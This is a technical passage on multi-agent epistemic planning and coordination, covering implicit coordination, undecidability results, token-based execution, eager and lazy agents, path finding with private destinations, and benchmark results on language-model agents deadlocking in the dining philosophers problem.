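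The definition requires much less than common knowledge of where the key is. It nests one level of knowledge per step, so a finite plan needs only finitely many levels, and each agent needs its knowledge only when its turn comes. Anne has to know that after the call Bob will know where the key is, but the plan would still work if Bob never realised that she knew this.

A planner can find the shortest such plan by breadth-first search, which tries all one-step plans, then all two-step plans, and so on. The only change from ordinary planning is that the planner shifts to the owner's view before it applies each action. In the key example, the search goes as follows:

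1. The planner tries "Bob takes the key" first. It shifts to Bob's view, which designates $w$ and $v$, and one of the two results leaves Bob without the key. The goal does not hold.
2. It tries "Anne calls Bob". It shifts to Anne's view, which designates only $w$, and the update leaves one world. The goal does not hold yet.
3. It extends the first attempt. After Bob has tried the mat, $m$ is false in both worlds, so Anne can't truthfully say that the key is there, and a second try by Bob changes nothing.
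4. It extends the second attempt with "Bob takes the key". Bob's view now has one world, the update gives him the key, and the search stops.

### When only some agents can find the plan

Not all the agents have to find the plan at the start. In another example from Engesser and colleagues, agent 1 has a letter for agent 3. Agents 2 and 3 know that the letter is for one of them, but not which. Agent 1 can exchange letters only with agent 2, who can also exchange them with agent 3. Everyone sees a letter change hands, but only the agent who receives it can read the name on the envelope.

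Agent 1 can verify the plan "1 passes the letter to 2, then 2 passes it to 3". Agents 2 and 3 can't, because for all they know the letter is for agent 2 and the second step would take it away from its addressee. This doesn't matter, because agent 1 makes the first move, and agent 2 then reads the envelope and can find the remaining step itself, as agent 1 expected.

Agent 2 can also plan ahead if it looks for a policy rather than a fixed sequence of actions. In its policy, agent 1 passes the letter on, and agent 2 then keeps the letter if it is addressed to agent 2 and passes it to agent 3 otherwise. An agent's policy must assign the same action to any two situations the agent cannot tell apart, because the agent could not follow a policy that required it to distinguish them. A planner finds policies with an AND-OR search, which must find one good action at each point (OR) and a continuation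 for every world that might be the actual one (AND).

Engesser and colleagues prove that while the team follows an implicitly coordinated policy, in every situation before the goal some agent can find such a policy from its own view that gives it an action to take. If no agent can find one at the start, nobody has a guaranteed way to begin. This would happen if Anne had no phone. A central computer that knew where the key was could still use the plan "Bob takes the key", but the two friends would have no implicitly coordinated plan.

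The theorem covers a team that follows a single policy. Agents who plan separately may choose incompatible policies and have to replan. They never need to take an action that leaves every agent without a plan, but they can get into a livelock, where they keep acting and replanning without reaching the goal. Whether this happens depends on how they plan, for example on whether each agent prefers to act itself or to leave the work to others.

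### How the planner performs

Engesser and colleagues tested their planner on two problems, one of which is the Russian cards problem. Alice and Bob each hold three of seven cards, numbered 0 to 6, and Eve holds the last one. Each player sees only their own cards. Alice and Bob have to tell each other their hands using only public statements, without letting Eve learn who holds any card other than her own.

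There are 140 possible deals, each represented by a world. Alice, who holds 0, 1 and 2, considers four of these worlds possible. Engesser and colleagues simplified the problem by requiring Alice to name five possible hands, including her own, and Bob to reply by naming Eve's card. Alice still had 46,376 statements to choose from.

The planner took about two hours and 600 MB of memory to find a solution in which Alice says that her hand is one of 012, 034, 156, 236 and 245. Bob holds at least one card from each of the four false hands, so he can rule them all out. Eve can rule out only two. If she holds 3, for example, she is left with 012, 156 and 245. Each of the other six cards is in at least one of these hands and missing from at least one, so she can't tell whether Alice or Bob holds it.

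The other test is a larger version of the letter problem, on random networks that show which agents can pass letters to each other. In MailTell, whoever receives the letter learns the addressee's name. In MailCheck, an agent can learn only whether the letter is for itself, so in the worst case the letter has to pass through every agent. The figures are averages over 100 trials.

| Agents | MailTell: path length | MailTell: run time | MailCheck: path length | MailCheck: run time |
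|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.02 s | 10.4 | 0.02 s |
| 20 | 2.3 | 0.14 s | 21.7 | 1.14 s |
| 30 | 3.1 | 0.65 s | 33.2 | 38.76 s |
| 40 | 3.7 | 2.38 s | not tested | not tested |
| 50 | 3.6 | 5.02 s | not tested | not tested |

Planning time grows exponentially with plan length, as in ordinary planning. Reasoning about knowledge adds comparatively little, because there is only one world for each possible addressee and no action adds more. Engesser and colleagues also designed the actions so that the letter's position is always common knowledge. The results would probably be much worse if agents could lose track of it.

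### What the agents still have to have in common

Each agent in these examples plans from its own view, but the views differ only in which worlds are designated. The method treats the worlds, everyone's links, the event models, the owners of the actions and the joint goal as common knowledge. Anne can predict that Bob won't look under the mat because she knows he can't tell $w$ from $v$. The location of the key can be private, but it has to be common knowledge who might be unsure about it.

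Agents that start from different models can each reason correctly and still fail as a team. Suppose Anne wrongly thinks that Bob saw her hide the key. Her model has a single world, in which Bob knows $m$, so "Bob takes the key" is an implicitly coordinated plan and she sees no reason to call. Bob's model still has two worlds, and no plan guarantees that he gets the key. Both wait, so they are deadlocked.

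If Anne were merely unsure whether Bob saw her, a common model could include both a world in which he did and one in which he did not. She would then have to call, because otherwise the plan would fail in one of the worlds she considers possible. But Anne and Bob would have to share this larger model, so the assumption of a common model remains.

In the models so far, an agent always considers the actual world possible, so a plan that works in every world it considers possible will work in reality. Burigana and Fabiano distinguish this logic of knowledge, S5, from a logic of belief, KD45, in which an agent's beliefs must be consistent but can be wrong, so such a plan may fail.

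A private action is enough to take a team from a state in which every agent considers the actual world possible to one in which some do not. In Burigana and Fabiano's example, the left-hand agent moves block b2 from b1 to b3 while the other two are not looking. The event model has one event for the move and one in which nothing happens, and the other agents consider only the second possible. After the update, they believe that b2 is still on b1, so they no longer consider the actual world possible. Similarly, if a neighbour took the key unseen after Anne's call, Bob would arrive certain of his plan but find no key under the mat.

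The left-hand agent knows that the others are now mistaken, because the common model includes their outdated beliefs, so it can plan to correct them. However, the product update can't properly represent a simple correction. If the left-hand agent announces that b2 is on b3, the update deletes every world in which this is false, including every world the other two considered possible. An agent believes whatever holds in all the worlds it considers possible, so an agent with no such worlds believes everything, including contradictions. Planning for mistakes and their correction therefore requires a richer model, such as one in which agents also keep track of less plausible worlds.

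### Why no algorithm solves every task

Bolander, Charrier and colleagues (2020), in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning*, trace the difficulty of epistemic planning to the size of its states. With $n$ facts that can be true or false, a single agent who sees everything can encounter at most $2^n$ states. An agent who sees only part of the situation has to plan over sets of these states, of which there are at most $2^{2^n}$. Because this number is finite, a planner can in principle check every state and report that no plan exists. With several agents who reason about one another, the number of states may have no limit, as in the generals' ever-longer chain of worlds.

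An algorithm can still decide the generals' task. Decidability depends mostly on how deeply the actions' preconditions nest statements about knowledge. A statement that doesn't mention knowledge has modal depth 0, "Bob knows $m$" has depth 1, and "Anne knows that Bob knows $m$" has depth 2. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) summarises the earlier results and settles a case that had been open.

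| Modal depth of preconditions | What actions can change | Can an algorithm always tell whether a plan exists? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Knowledge, and facts in ways that don't depend on knowledge | Yes |
| At most 1 | Knowledge, and facts in ways that don't depend on knowledge | No |
| At most 2 | Only knowledge | No |
| At most 1 | Only knowledge | No (Achilleos) |

Achilleos uses a puzzle that Emil Post showed to be undecidable. The player has unlimited copies of several types of domino. Each type has a string of 0s and 1s on its top half and another on its bottom half. The task is to lay dominoes in a row so that the top and bottom spell the same string. With the types 1/101, 10/00 and 011/11, for example, the row 1/101, 011/11, 10/00, 011/11 spells 101110011 on both halves. No algorithm can tell for every set of dominoes whether such a row exists.

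The proof turns any set of dominoes into a planning task. The epistemic state contains two chains of worlds, one for the top string and one for the bottom. In the first stage of a plan, each action adds a domino by lengthening both chains. In the second stage, actions remove the last symbol from both chains if the symbols match. The plan reaches the goal if both chains disappear, so a plan exists exactly when the dominoes have a solution. An algorithm that could always determine whether a plan exists would therefore solve Post's puzzle.

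The undecidability result holds for any team of two or more agents, even if their knowledge is perfectly accurate. For a single agent who knows what it doesn't know, an algorithm can always decide whether a plan exists. Even in the undecidable cases, a breadth-first planner finds a plan whenever there is one, given enough time and memory. When there is no plan, it may search forever, and there is no general way to tell whether a running search will succeed.

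### Actions that never add worlds

One way to make the problem decidable is to allow only actions that cannot increase the number of worlds in the state. Engesser and Miller (2020), in *Implicit Coordination Using FOND Planning*, require that each action's events can be divided into groups, so that agents can confuse two events only if they are in the same group, and no two events in a group are possible in the same world. Each group therefore produces no more worlds than there were before. If an action has several groups, their results are unconnected, and the planner can keep only the part that contains the actual world.

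Bob's attempt to take the key qualifies, because the key is either under the mat or not. Sending a messenger who may be captured does not, because both outcomes are possible in the same world and the sender can't tell which occurred. The unseen block move doesn't qualify for much the same reason. In this fragment, agents can start out uncertain about anything, and an action can have random outcomes, but no action can leave the team more uncertain overall than it was at the start.

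Because the number of worlds never grows, a planner can describe the whole epistemic state with a fixed list of true-or-false facts. In the key example, eight are enough:

- whether $m$ and $h$ are true in each of the two worlds (four facts)
- whether Anne, and whether Bob, can tell the worlds apart (two facts)
- whether each world is the designated one (two facts)

At the start, three of these are true: $m$ holds in $w$, Anne can tell the worlds apart, and $w$ is designated.

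Engesser and Miller then replace the perspective shift with random jumps. They split each action into two steps, "choose" and "apply". In the "choose" step, the designated mark jumps at random to any world that the action's owner cannot tell apart from the current one. The "apply" step carries out the action there. The planner looks for a policy that reaches the goal wherever the mark jumps, which amounts to a policy in which the acting agent knows that each step is right. If the planner chooses "Bob takes the key" first, the mark may jump to $v$, where Bob finds nothing. If it chooses Anne's call first, the mark stays on $w$. After the call, Bob can tell the worlds apart, so the mark also stays on $w$ when he takes the key.

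This turns epistemic planning into fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning, for which efficient programs already exist. They need a small modification to treat two descriptions as the same state if they represent the same knowledge. Otherwise the planner could fail to detect loops in a policy.

Deciding whether a suitable policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, so the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the task. Perspective shifts contribute to this difficulty. If no action has random outcomes, finding a plan for a central controller is only PSPACE-complete, which researchers generally believe is easier, but finding a policy for agents who plan separately is still EXPTIME-complete. Engesser and Miller show that one agent's uncertainty about another's situation can have the same effect as a random outcome.

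They compared this approach with the planner of Engesser and colleagues on corridor puzzles, in which two to four robots have to get past each other without knowing one another's destinations. Both planners handled small puzzles with two robots well and took much longer with three or four. With a search heuristic, the FOND planner was considerably faster on the larger puzzles and solved the largest one, where the other planner ran out of its 32 GB of memory.

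### Writing the initial state down

Until recently, each epistemic planner had its own input format, which made planners hard to compare. EPDDL, the language that Burigana and Fabiano defined for the 2026 competition, covers all of dynamic epistemic logic. To describe an initial state, an author can specify an epistemic model with one or more designated worlds. For the key example, the author would list:

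- the worlds $w$ and $v$
- the facts true in each ($m$ in $w$, nothing in $v$)
- the links (Bob's between $w$ and $v$, and each agent's from every world to itself)
- the designated worlds ($w$ alone for the outside view or Anne's, both for Bob's)

Writing out every world becomes impractical when there are many facts. A finitary S5 theory is a shorter description, from which a planner can construct the worlds itself. It states some facts about the actual world and adds statements of common knowledge, each saying that an agent knows a fact, knows whether it is true, or doesn't know whether it is true. For the key, three statements are enough:

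$$m, \qquad C(K_{Anne}\,m \vee K_{Anne}\neg m), \qquad C(\neg K_{Bob}\,m \wedge \neg K_{Bob}\neg m)$$

In this description, the key is under the mat, and it is common knowledge that Anne knows whether it is there and that Bob doesn't. The only models that fit the description are equivalent to the one with $w$ and $v$. The notation makes the remaining assumption explicit, because every statement about the agents' knowledge is inside a $C$.

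EPDDL also lets users define libraries of action types, such as public announcements or private moves, which differ in who sees what. Developers can declare that their planner handles only some types, so contest organisers can compare it fairly with others. The International Epistemic Planning Competition, held at the ICAPS planning conference in Dublin in summer 2026, was the first contest to compare planners this way. It ranked them by the number of problems they solved correctly, then by the range of problems they could handle, and then by time and memory. Second place went to DEPTH, a planner by Halim Djerroud that uses heuristics to guide its search through epistemic states, according to *DEPTH récompensé lors de la première International Epistemic Planning Competition (IEPC 2026)*, an announcement from his laboratory, LISV, in France.

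The competition tested planning about knowledge more than coordination between separate planners. Its task files do not say which agent owns an action, and an answer is a single sequence of actions for the whole team. A task's author can add a precondition that the acting agent knows the action is possible, but the format doesn't require the agent to know that the action will lead to the goal. If the key example were a competition problem with only $w$ designated, "Bob takes the key" would be a correct answer even without the call.

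## When agents choose differently among good plans

A team can fail even when nobody is missing any information, because its members may choose different plans. Suppose somebody knocks at Anne and Bob's door, both want it open, and either could open it. The plan in which Anne opens it and the plan in which Bob opens it are both certain to work. But if Anne chooses the plan in which Bob acts, and Bob chooses the plan in which Anne acts, each waits for the other and the door stays shut.

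*Epistemic Planning Tutorial* (Bolander, Engesser and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to show the limit of implicit coordination. An implicitly coordinated plan ensures that each agent will know what its step achieves when its turn comes, but not that the agent intends to take that step. Game theorists call this equilibrium selection, the problem of settling on one of several stable outcomes. A cooperative team has an easier version of the problem because its members have the same preferences, as *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) points out, but they still have to arrive at the same outcome.

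### Lazy and eager agents

Bolander and colleagues sort agents by the policies they choose. They assume that an agent always picks a policy that it knows will succeed, if there is one. They also assume that the policy covers every situation from which the team could still reach the goal, so that an unexpected move by a teammate never leaves an agent without a policy to follow. The types differ in how an agent chooses among such policies:

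- A lazy agent uses its own actions only where every policy that it knows will succeed requires one.
- A naively eager agent uses an action of its own wherever at least one such policy does.
- An optimally eager agent considers only the policies with the lowest cost, which is roughly the number of actions in the worst case. Among these, it uses an action of its own wherever it can.

Two lazy agents produce the deadlock at the door, but naively eager agents never deadlock. If Anne is waiting, her policy has Bob act. By the definition of a policy, Bob must then know that his action is possible and that the policy will succeed from there. He therefore has at least one policy that he knows will succeed and in which he acts, so if he is eager, he acts.

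Eagerness causes a different failure. A chess piece stands on cell 3 in a row of five cells. Agent 1 can push it one cell to the left, agent 2 can push it one cell to the right, and the goal is to get it to cell 1 or cell 5. Both agents see everything. From any cell in between, some successful policy starts with a push to the left and another starts with a push to the right, so a naively eager agent 1 always pushes left and a naively eager agent 2 always pushes right. If they take turns, starting with agent 1, the piece moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever.

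How much this matters in practice depends on the order in which the agents push. If a coin toss decided who pushed each time, the piece would reach an end after four pushes on average. But the task doesn't fix the order, so a guarantee of success has to hold for every order, including strict alternation.

### Whose uncertainty counts

Optimally eager agents solve this task. From cell 3, both directions take two pushes, so each agent prefers to push the piece its own way. If agent 1 pushes first, the piece moves to cell 2, where going left takes one more push and going right takes three. Agent 2's best policy is then to let agent 1 finish, and the piece reaches cell 1 after two pushes in total.

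For this to work, the agents have to agree on which policies are shortest, and agents with different knowledge may not. In a variant by Bolander and colleagues, the piece is still on cell 3, but agent 1 cannot tell whether it is on cell 3 or cell 4, and agent 2 cannot tell whether it is on cell 2 or cell 3. Suppose each agent counts the pushes needed from the worst cell it considers possible. For agent 1, going right takes at most two pushes and going left up to three, so it waits for agent 2 to push right. For agent 2, the numbers are reversed, so it waits for agent 1 to push left. Each has a policy that is certain to succeed and looks shortest to it, but they are deadlocked.

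Agent 2's mistake is to count agent 1's pushes using its own knowledge. Agent 2 can rule out cell 4, but agent 1 can't, and agent 1 is the one who would have to push until it was sure. Bolander and colleagues therefore define a perspective-sensitive cost, which counts each action from the point of view of the agent who performs it:

$$\kappa_\pi(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \pi \text{ prescribes no action in } s \\ 1 + \max\limits_{a,\,s'} \kappa_\pi(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

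Here $a$ ranges over the actions that the policy $\pi$ prescribes in state $s$. For each action, $s'$ ranges over every state that the action's owner thinks could result. To find these states, the planner shifts to the owner's view and applies the product update. An agent that is unsure of the current state takes the highest cost among the states it considers possible.

The calculation for the policy of going left starts by shifting from cell 3 to agent 1's view, in which the piece is on cell 3 or cell 4. One push takes it to cell 2 or cell 3, a second takes it to cell 1 or cell 2, and the worst case requires a third. Agent 2 also gets a total of 3, because it too has to count from agent 1's view.

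| Policy | Agent 1's own count (cell 3 or 4) | Agent 2's own count (cell 2 or 3) | Perspective-sensitive cost, for both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 pushes left | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Agent 2 pushes right | 2 | 3 | 3 |

With the costs equal, each eager agent chooses to push. If agent 1 pushes first, agent 2 assigns a cost of 2 to going left, because agent 1 now thinks the piece is on cell 2 or cell 3. Going right still costs 3, so agent 2 stops competing.

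As with the key under the mat, the agents still have to know what each of them is unsure about. If agent 2 wrongly thought that agent 1 could see the piece, it would again count two pushes to the left and go back to waiting.

### When optimally eager agents succeed

With perspective-sensitive costs, optimally eager agents never deadlock, even if they know different things. Suppose that agent 1 waits for agent 2, agent 2 waits for agent 3, and so on. Agent 1's cost already accounts for agent 2's uncertainty, so agent 2's best policy cannot cost more than agent 1's, and the cost never rises along the chain. If the chain led back to agent 1, all the costs in it would be equal, and agent 1 would have had a policy with the same cost in which it acted itself. An eager agent would have chosen that policy, so the chain must end with an agent who acts.

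Bolander and colleagues can rule out endless executions only when all the agents observe the same things. The agents may be unsure whether the piece is on cell 2 or cell 3, as long as they share the same uncertainty at the start and after every action. They then all calculate the same cost, and each action reduces it by at least one for the whole team, so a task with a cost of 3 is over after at most three actions. Since the agents cannot stop in a deadlock either, they always reach the goal.

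When the agents know different things, an action that brings one agent closer to the goal can take another further away. Suppose both agents can see that the piece is on cell 3. Agent 1 knows that cell 1 is a target but not whether cell 5 is, and agent 2 knows that cell 5 is a target but not whether cell 1 is. Both cells are targets, and reaching either is enough. A push to the left reduces the number of pushes agent 1 needs to reach its known target from two to one, but raises the number agent 2 needs from two to three. Agent 2 then pushes the piece back, and they can continue like this forever.

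Changing the agents' preferences would not help. The only plan agent 1 knows will succeed is to push left all the way, and the only one agent 2 knows will succeed is to push right all the way. Each agent therefore has only one plan to choose, whether it is lazy, eager or of any other type. Bolander and colleagues conclude that for any team of two or more agents, whatever their types, there is a solvable task on which the team can fail.

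The theorem does not rule out success on particular tasks. It also assumes that an agent's policy depends only on the current state. Bolander and colleagues suggest that if policies could also depend on earlier actions, agent 2 might infer from agent 1's first push that cell 1 is a target.

### Path finding with known destinations

Computing a policy for every situation that could arise takes a lot of computation. The robots in Nebel and colleagues' work don't need such a policy because they replan after unexpected moves. When the map, the positions and all the destinations are common knowledge, replanning raises the same problem of conflicting plans, and it is easier to measure what each solution requires.

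Lazy robots can deadlock, as the two robots on four cells did when each planned for the other to go first. Naive eagerness can again go on forever. In one of Nebel and colleagues' examples, eight cells, v1 to v8, form a ring. Robot S on v2 and robot C on v6 have to swap places. If both go round the same way, they need four moves each, but naively eager robots may do this instead:

1. S plans to go clockwise and moves from v2 to v3.
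2. C had planned for both of them to go counterclockwise. It replans with itself moving first, and moves from v6 to v5.
3. S replans to go counterclockwise and moves back from v3 to v2.
4. C replans to go clockwise and moves back from v5 to v6.

Both robots are now back where they started. Each robot's new plan undoes its last move, so the team returns to an earlier arrangement even though none of the plans visits the same arrangement twice.

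Optimally eager robots consider only shortest plans, so once S has gone clockwise, C does too. Nebel and colleagues prove that such robots always succeed if the task is solvable. Suppose the shortest plan has $n$ moves. All the robots calculate the same $n$, and at least one has a shortest plan that begins with its own move. After that move, the shortest plan has $n-1$ moves. Robots that expected the move keep the rest of their plan, and the others find a new plan of length $n-1$. The team reaches the goal in exactly $n$ moves, as few as a central planner would need, even if the robots' plans differ at every step.

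Optimal eagerness can require a lot of computation. Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it in a reasonable time for every large task. Sliding-tile puzzles like the 15-puzzle, on boards of any size, are a special case of this problem. A robot may have to find a new shortest plan after every move that it did not expect. Finding just any plan takes only polynomial time, but optimally eager robots need a shortest one because their guarantee relies on everyone arriving at the same $n$.

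Conservative eager robots avoid the hard problem. When such a robot replans, it looks for a plan from the initial arrangement that begins with all the moves the team has already made. Plans need not be short, but they may not repeat an arrangement, so the team can never return to one. There are finitely many arrangements, and some eager robot always tries to move until the goal is reached, so the team eventually reaches it.

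"Eventually" can be a very long time. Suppose three robots each have their own strip of two cells, with the start at one end and the destination at the other. Three moves would be enough. Write 0 for a robot at its start and 1 for a robot at its destination. Conservative eager robots may pass through all eight arrangements:

$$000 \to 001 \to 011 \to 010 \to 110 \to 100 \to 101 \to 111$$

At 011, the third robot leaves its destination because it is eager and a plan still exists that begins with its own move and repeats no arrangement. At 110, the third robot could finish the task in one move, but the second robot happens to move first. Each additional robot doubles the number of arrangements. With 21 robots, a task that needs 21 moves could take 2,097,151, and the robots would have to remember all of them.

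This worst case depends on an unlucky order of moves, but it shows what a team gains by being able to announce a plan beforehand. A central planner could quickly compute a plan that is somewhat longer than necessary and send it to everyone. Nebel and colleagues' robots cannot do this, so they must either do hard computations or risk an extremely long execution.

### Passing a token

A designer can change the rules of the task instead of changing how agents choose their plans. *Token-based Execution Semantics for Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (Engesser, Mattmüller and colleagues, 2020) introduces a token that only one agent can hold at a time. An agent can act only while it holds the token, and it can give it to any other agent. At the start nobody has the token, and any agent may take it. Assigning it at random would be worse, because sometimes only one agent can find a plan at the start.

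The token solves the chess-piece task with private targets. Both agents want it. If agent 1 gets it first, it keeps the token and pushes the piece to cell 2 and then to cell 1, which finishes the task. Agent 2 would prefer to push right, but it can't without the token.

Engesser and colleagues prove that with the token every execution ends, provided that all agents choose policies that have the lowest perspective-sensitive cost and cover every situation. Each action by the holder reduces the cost of its policy by at least one. Passing the token does too, and the new holder's best policy cannot cost more than the rest of the old holder's policy. The cost therefore falls with every step until it reaches zero. Without a token, an agent could act when the last agent to act had planned for it to wait, and the cost could rise again.

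The agents still have to be eager at the beginning, because lazy agents could each wait for another to pick up the token, just as they waited for each other to open the door.

Passing the token is an action, so the planner has to give it a cost. If it costs as much as any other action, agents may choose plans with more real work to avoid passing the token. If it costs nothing, the proof no longer holds, because agents could pass the token around forever without their costs ever falling. Engesser and colleagues suggest a very small positive cost as a compromise.

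A more serious drawback is that the token makes some solvable tasks unsolvable. Suppose agent 1 has an object that either agent 2 or agent 3 wants, and it doesn't know which. Without a token, it can put the object on the table, and whoever wants it will pick it up. With a token, agent 1 also has to decide who gets the token. If it chooses agent 2, but agent 3 wants the object and agent 2 doesn't know this, nobody can finish the task.

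A policy therefore still works with a token only if, after each action, the agent who just acted can name someone who can take the next step. According to Engesser and colleagues, most of the tasks studied in this field have such policies. Giving the token to several agents at once would make the remaining policies work too, but agents could then pass it to everyone each time, and the endless executions would return.

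Replanning causes one more problem. Two agents on opposite sides of a building want to get a football onto its roof. The ball starts with the left agent, whose kick may land it on the roof or send it over to the right agent. The right agent never misses. Each agent can see the ball only when it is on their own side. Without a token, they always succeed because the left agent kicks, and the right agent kicks too if the ball comes over.

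Now suppose they have a token and the left agent's kick lands on the roof. The left agent can't see this and passes the token in case the right agent needs to kick. The right agent sees no ball and thinks the left agent may still have it, so she passes the token back. Both replan each time from what they know, and pass the token back and forth forever, although they have already achieved the goal.

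Engesser and colleagues prevent this by making the goal stricter. Let $t_i$ stand for "agent $i$ has the token". The new goal is

$$\gamma' = \gamma \wedge \bigwedge_i (t_i \rightarrow K_i \gamma)$$

so whoever holds the token at the end must know that the original goal $\gamma$ holds. If the left agent can also throw the ball over the building reliably, he now does that and passes the token, and the right agent kicks the ball onto the roof and knows that she has succeeded. If he can only kick, no policy is certain to meet the stricter goal, because after a lucky kick neither agent can ever find out where the ball is.

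### Acting at the same moment

Eagerness resolves a tie because only one agent moves at a time and the others see the move. If both agents pushed the chess piece from cell 3 at the same moment with equal force in opposite directions, it would stay where it was, and both would have the same reason to push again. Agents who act simultaneously need another way to break the tie.

*A New Formalism* describes an algorithm that Boutilier published in 1999, in which agents choose at random among their optimal actions until their choices fit together. If two agents each push with probability one half, exactly one of them pushes in half of all rounds, so they take two rounds on average to coordinate. This works well if a failed attempt does little harm, but it would be a bad way for two cars to decide which crosses a junction first.

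Agents can also break ties with a fixed order of priority. Each tie can have its own rule. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (2013) explains that if all agents know the values of the options, they follow an optimal policy for the whole task by coordinating on the choice in each state. But every agent must use the same order. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) warns that alphabetical order is fragile when language-model agents describe the same situation in different languages. In English, "left" comes before "right", but in French, "droite" (right) comes before "gauche" (left), so two agents with the same rule would pick opposite directions.

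Language-model agents run into these problems in practice. *DPBench* (2026) tests them on the dining philosophers, a computer science problem in which philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, each waits forever for the fork on the right. When five agents acted simultaneously and could not communicate, between 25% (GPT-5.2) and 90% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of runs ended in deadlock. When the agents acted one at a time, four of the six kinds of agent tested never deadlocked.

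Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, but two prompts each reduced its deadlocks to zero. One gave a rule for breaking the symmetry, and the other set an order for picking up the forks. In the standard version of the ordering rule, everyone reaches for the lower-numbered of their two forks first. The philosopher between fork 5 and fork 1 then reaches for fork 1, so the five can never form a circle in which each holds one fork and waits for the next.

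Having each agent think harder about the others may not help. *Theory of Scene* (2026) found that identical language-model agents without communication failed both to divide up targets and to agree on a common one. When the agents tried to predict one another, they chose different targets on tasks that required them to agree. Giving them public roles or adding randomness did not stop them from choosing the same targets when they needed to spread out. They did better on both kinds of task when they reasoned from the scene they could all see.

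### Which rules the agents have to know

Optimal eagerness works only if every agent follows it. Suppose agent 2 is optimally eager but agent 1 is naively eager. Agent 2 pushes the piece from cell 3 to cell 4, one push from the goal. Agent 1 pushes it back because it prefers to act itself, however long that takes, and this can go on forever. Conservative replanning has the same weakness. If one robot takes the team back to an earlier arrangement, its conservative teammates can no longer plan, because any plan that begins with the moves already made now repeats an arrangement.

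Still, the agents don't need to know that their teammates follow these rules, as long as the designer has installed the rules in every agent. The token rule is different because agents use it in their plans. An agent that gives the token away counts on the receiver to recognise that it may now act, and on all the others to keep still. In Engesser and colleagues' model, holding the token is a precondition of every action, and it is always common knowledge who holds it. If Anne handed Bob a token and he did not know what it was for, they would each wait for the other to act.

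Whether a tie-breaking convention has to be common knowledge depends on why the agents follow it. Robots programmed to always let the lower-numbered robot go first don't need to know anything about one another's programs. But if each agent follows the convention only because it expects the others to, then each must also expect that the others expect it to follow the convention, and so on. Common knowledge that everyone follows the convention is the natural way to support these expectations.

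A team's rules may guarantee success without any agent knowing that the team will succeed. An optimally eager agent knows that its own policy would work if everyone followed it, but its teammates may be following other policies, and it cannot predict the combined result without knowing their rules. This makes no difference when a push has no penalty. If a half-finished task were worse than one never started, as it was for the two generals, a cautious agent would want to know its teammates' rules before making the first move.

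## Planning when each agent's goal is private

Optimally eager robots always succeed at path finding because they all calculate the same shortest length, which requires each to know the others' destinations. Nebel and colleagues also study multi-agent path finding under destination uncertainty, where each robot knows its own destination but has only a list of possible destinations for each of the others. In their lecture slides *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Nebel and Mattmüller (2019) explain that this problem was at first only a motivating example for epistemic planning, and that they hoped for better results on it than on the general problem.

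The robots still have a joint goal, which is for everybody to arrive. They just don't all know what it requires.

### What the robots still know in common

The robots' positions, written $\alpha$, and each robot $i$'s list of possible destinations, written $\beta(i)$, are common knowledge. A robot's true destination must be on its list, but only that robot knows which entry it is. No cell may be on two robots' lists, so no two robots have the same destination.

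An epistemic model of this situation would have one world for each combination of destinations, so it would have four worlds for two robots with two possible destinations each. The pair $(\alpha, \beta)$ describes all of these worlds at once, and no move adds a new one.

A robot on its destination can make a success announcement, which all the others observe. Its list then becomes empty, and it is not allowed to move again. The task is complete when every robot has announced. Without announcements, the robots could all be on their destinations and none of them would know that the others had finished.

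The announcement can be any event that is as public as the father's remark to the muddy children, not just a message. Nebel and colleagues give the examples of a logistics robot that starts to unload and an aircraft that stops at its gate. A robot may also cross its destination without making the announcement, and some tasks can't be solved unless robots are allowed to do this.

### A plan with branches

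Suppose four cells, v1 to v4, form a ring. Robot S is on v1, and its possible destinations are v2 and v3. Robot C is on v2, and its possible destinations are v1 and v4. S is really going to v3 and C to v4. S can make the following plan:

1. S moves from v1 to v4.
2. C moves from v2 to v1. If v1 is its destination, it announces.
3. S moves to v3 and, if its destination is v2, on to v2. It then announces.
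4. If C has not announced yet, it moves to v4 if that is its destination. It then announces.

This is a branching plan, because what a robot does can depend on its destination. S needs an instruction for each of C's possible destinations, because it doesn't know the true one. Step 3 also covers both of S's possible destinations, even though S knows it is going to v3. C has to be able to see that its move in step 2 will work, and C doesn't know where S is going. S therefore has to plan from C's point of view, as if it did not know its own destination either.

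Step 4 covers a case that will never happen, because if C's destination were v1, C would already have announced in step 2. But the method does not let robots draw conclusions from what a teammate failed to do, so the plan still has to include an action for C if it is on its destination and has not announced.

A plan is $i$-strong if robot $i$ can be sure that it will succeed, meaning that every execution ends with all the robots at their destinations and having announced. An execution must also never return to the same positions with the same lists. The cost of a plan is the number of actions, including announcements, in its longest execution. Here the cost is seven, with five moves and two announcements.

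S has a plan that takes fewer actions in total. It can go straight to v3 through v4 and announce, which leaves C free to reach v1 or v4. S needs three actions and C needs at most three, so the total is at most six.

### Stepping stones

After step 2 of the longer plan, S can reach both v2 and v3 without C having to move, and C can finish the task whichever one S goes to. Nebel and colleagues call such a situation a stepping stone for S. More precisely, a situation is a stepping stone for robot $i$ if:

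- $i$ can reach every destination on its list while the other robots stay where they are, and
- wherever $i$ ends up and announces, the remaining robots still have a plan that is certain to succeed.

Plans need to branch only at stepping stones. Suppose a plan gives C different moves for different destinations, and C doesn't announce in one of the branches. After that branch, the other agents know C's new position but nothing new about its destination, so the rest of the plan must work for every destination on C's list. C could therefore follow that branch whatever its destination, and the planner can delete the other branches. So the choice in step 2 is unnecessary, because C can move to v1 in either case and announce later.

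The planner can remove every branching point except those where all branches end with an announcement. At such a point, the robot must be able to reach all its possible destinations, and the others must be able to finish whichever one it reaches. These conditions make the point a stepping stone.

This limits how long plans have to be. Each use of a stepping stone ends with a robot's announcement, so an execution contains at most one per robot. On a map with $|V|$ cells, getting from one arrangement to another takes at most $O(|V|^3)$ moves. There are fewer robots than cells, so if a robot has a plan that is certain to succeed, it has one with a cost of at most

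$$|V| \cdot O(|V|^3) = O(|V|^4).$$

### Seven moves instead of five

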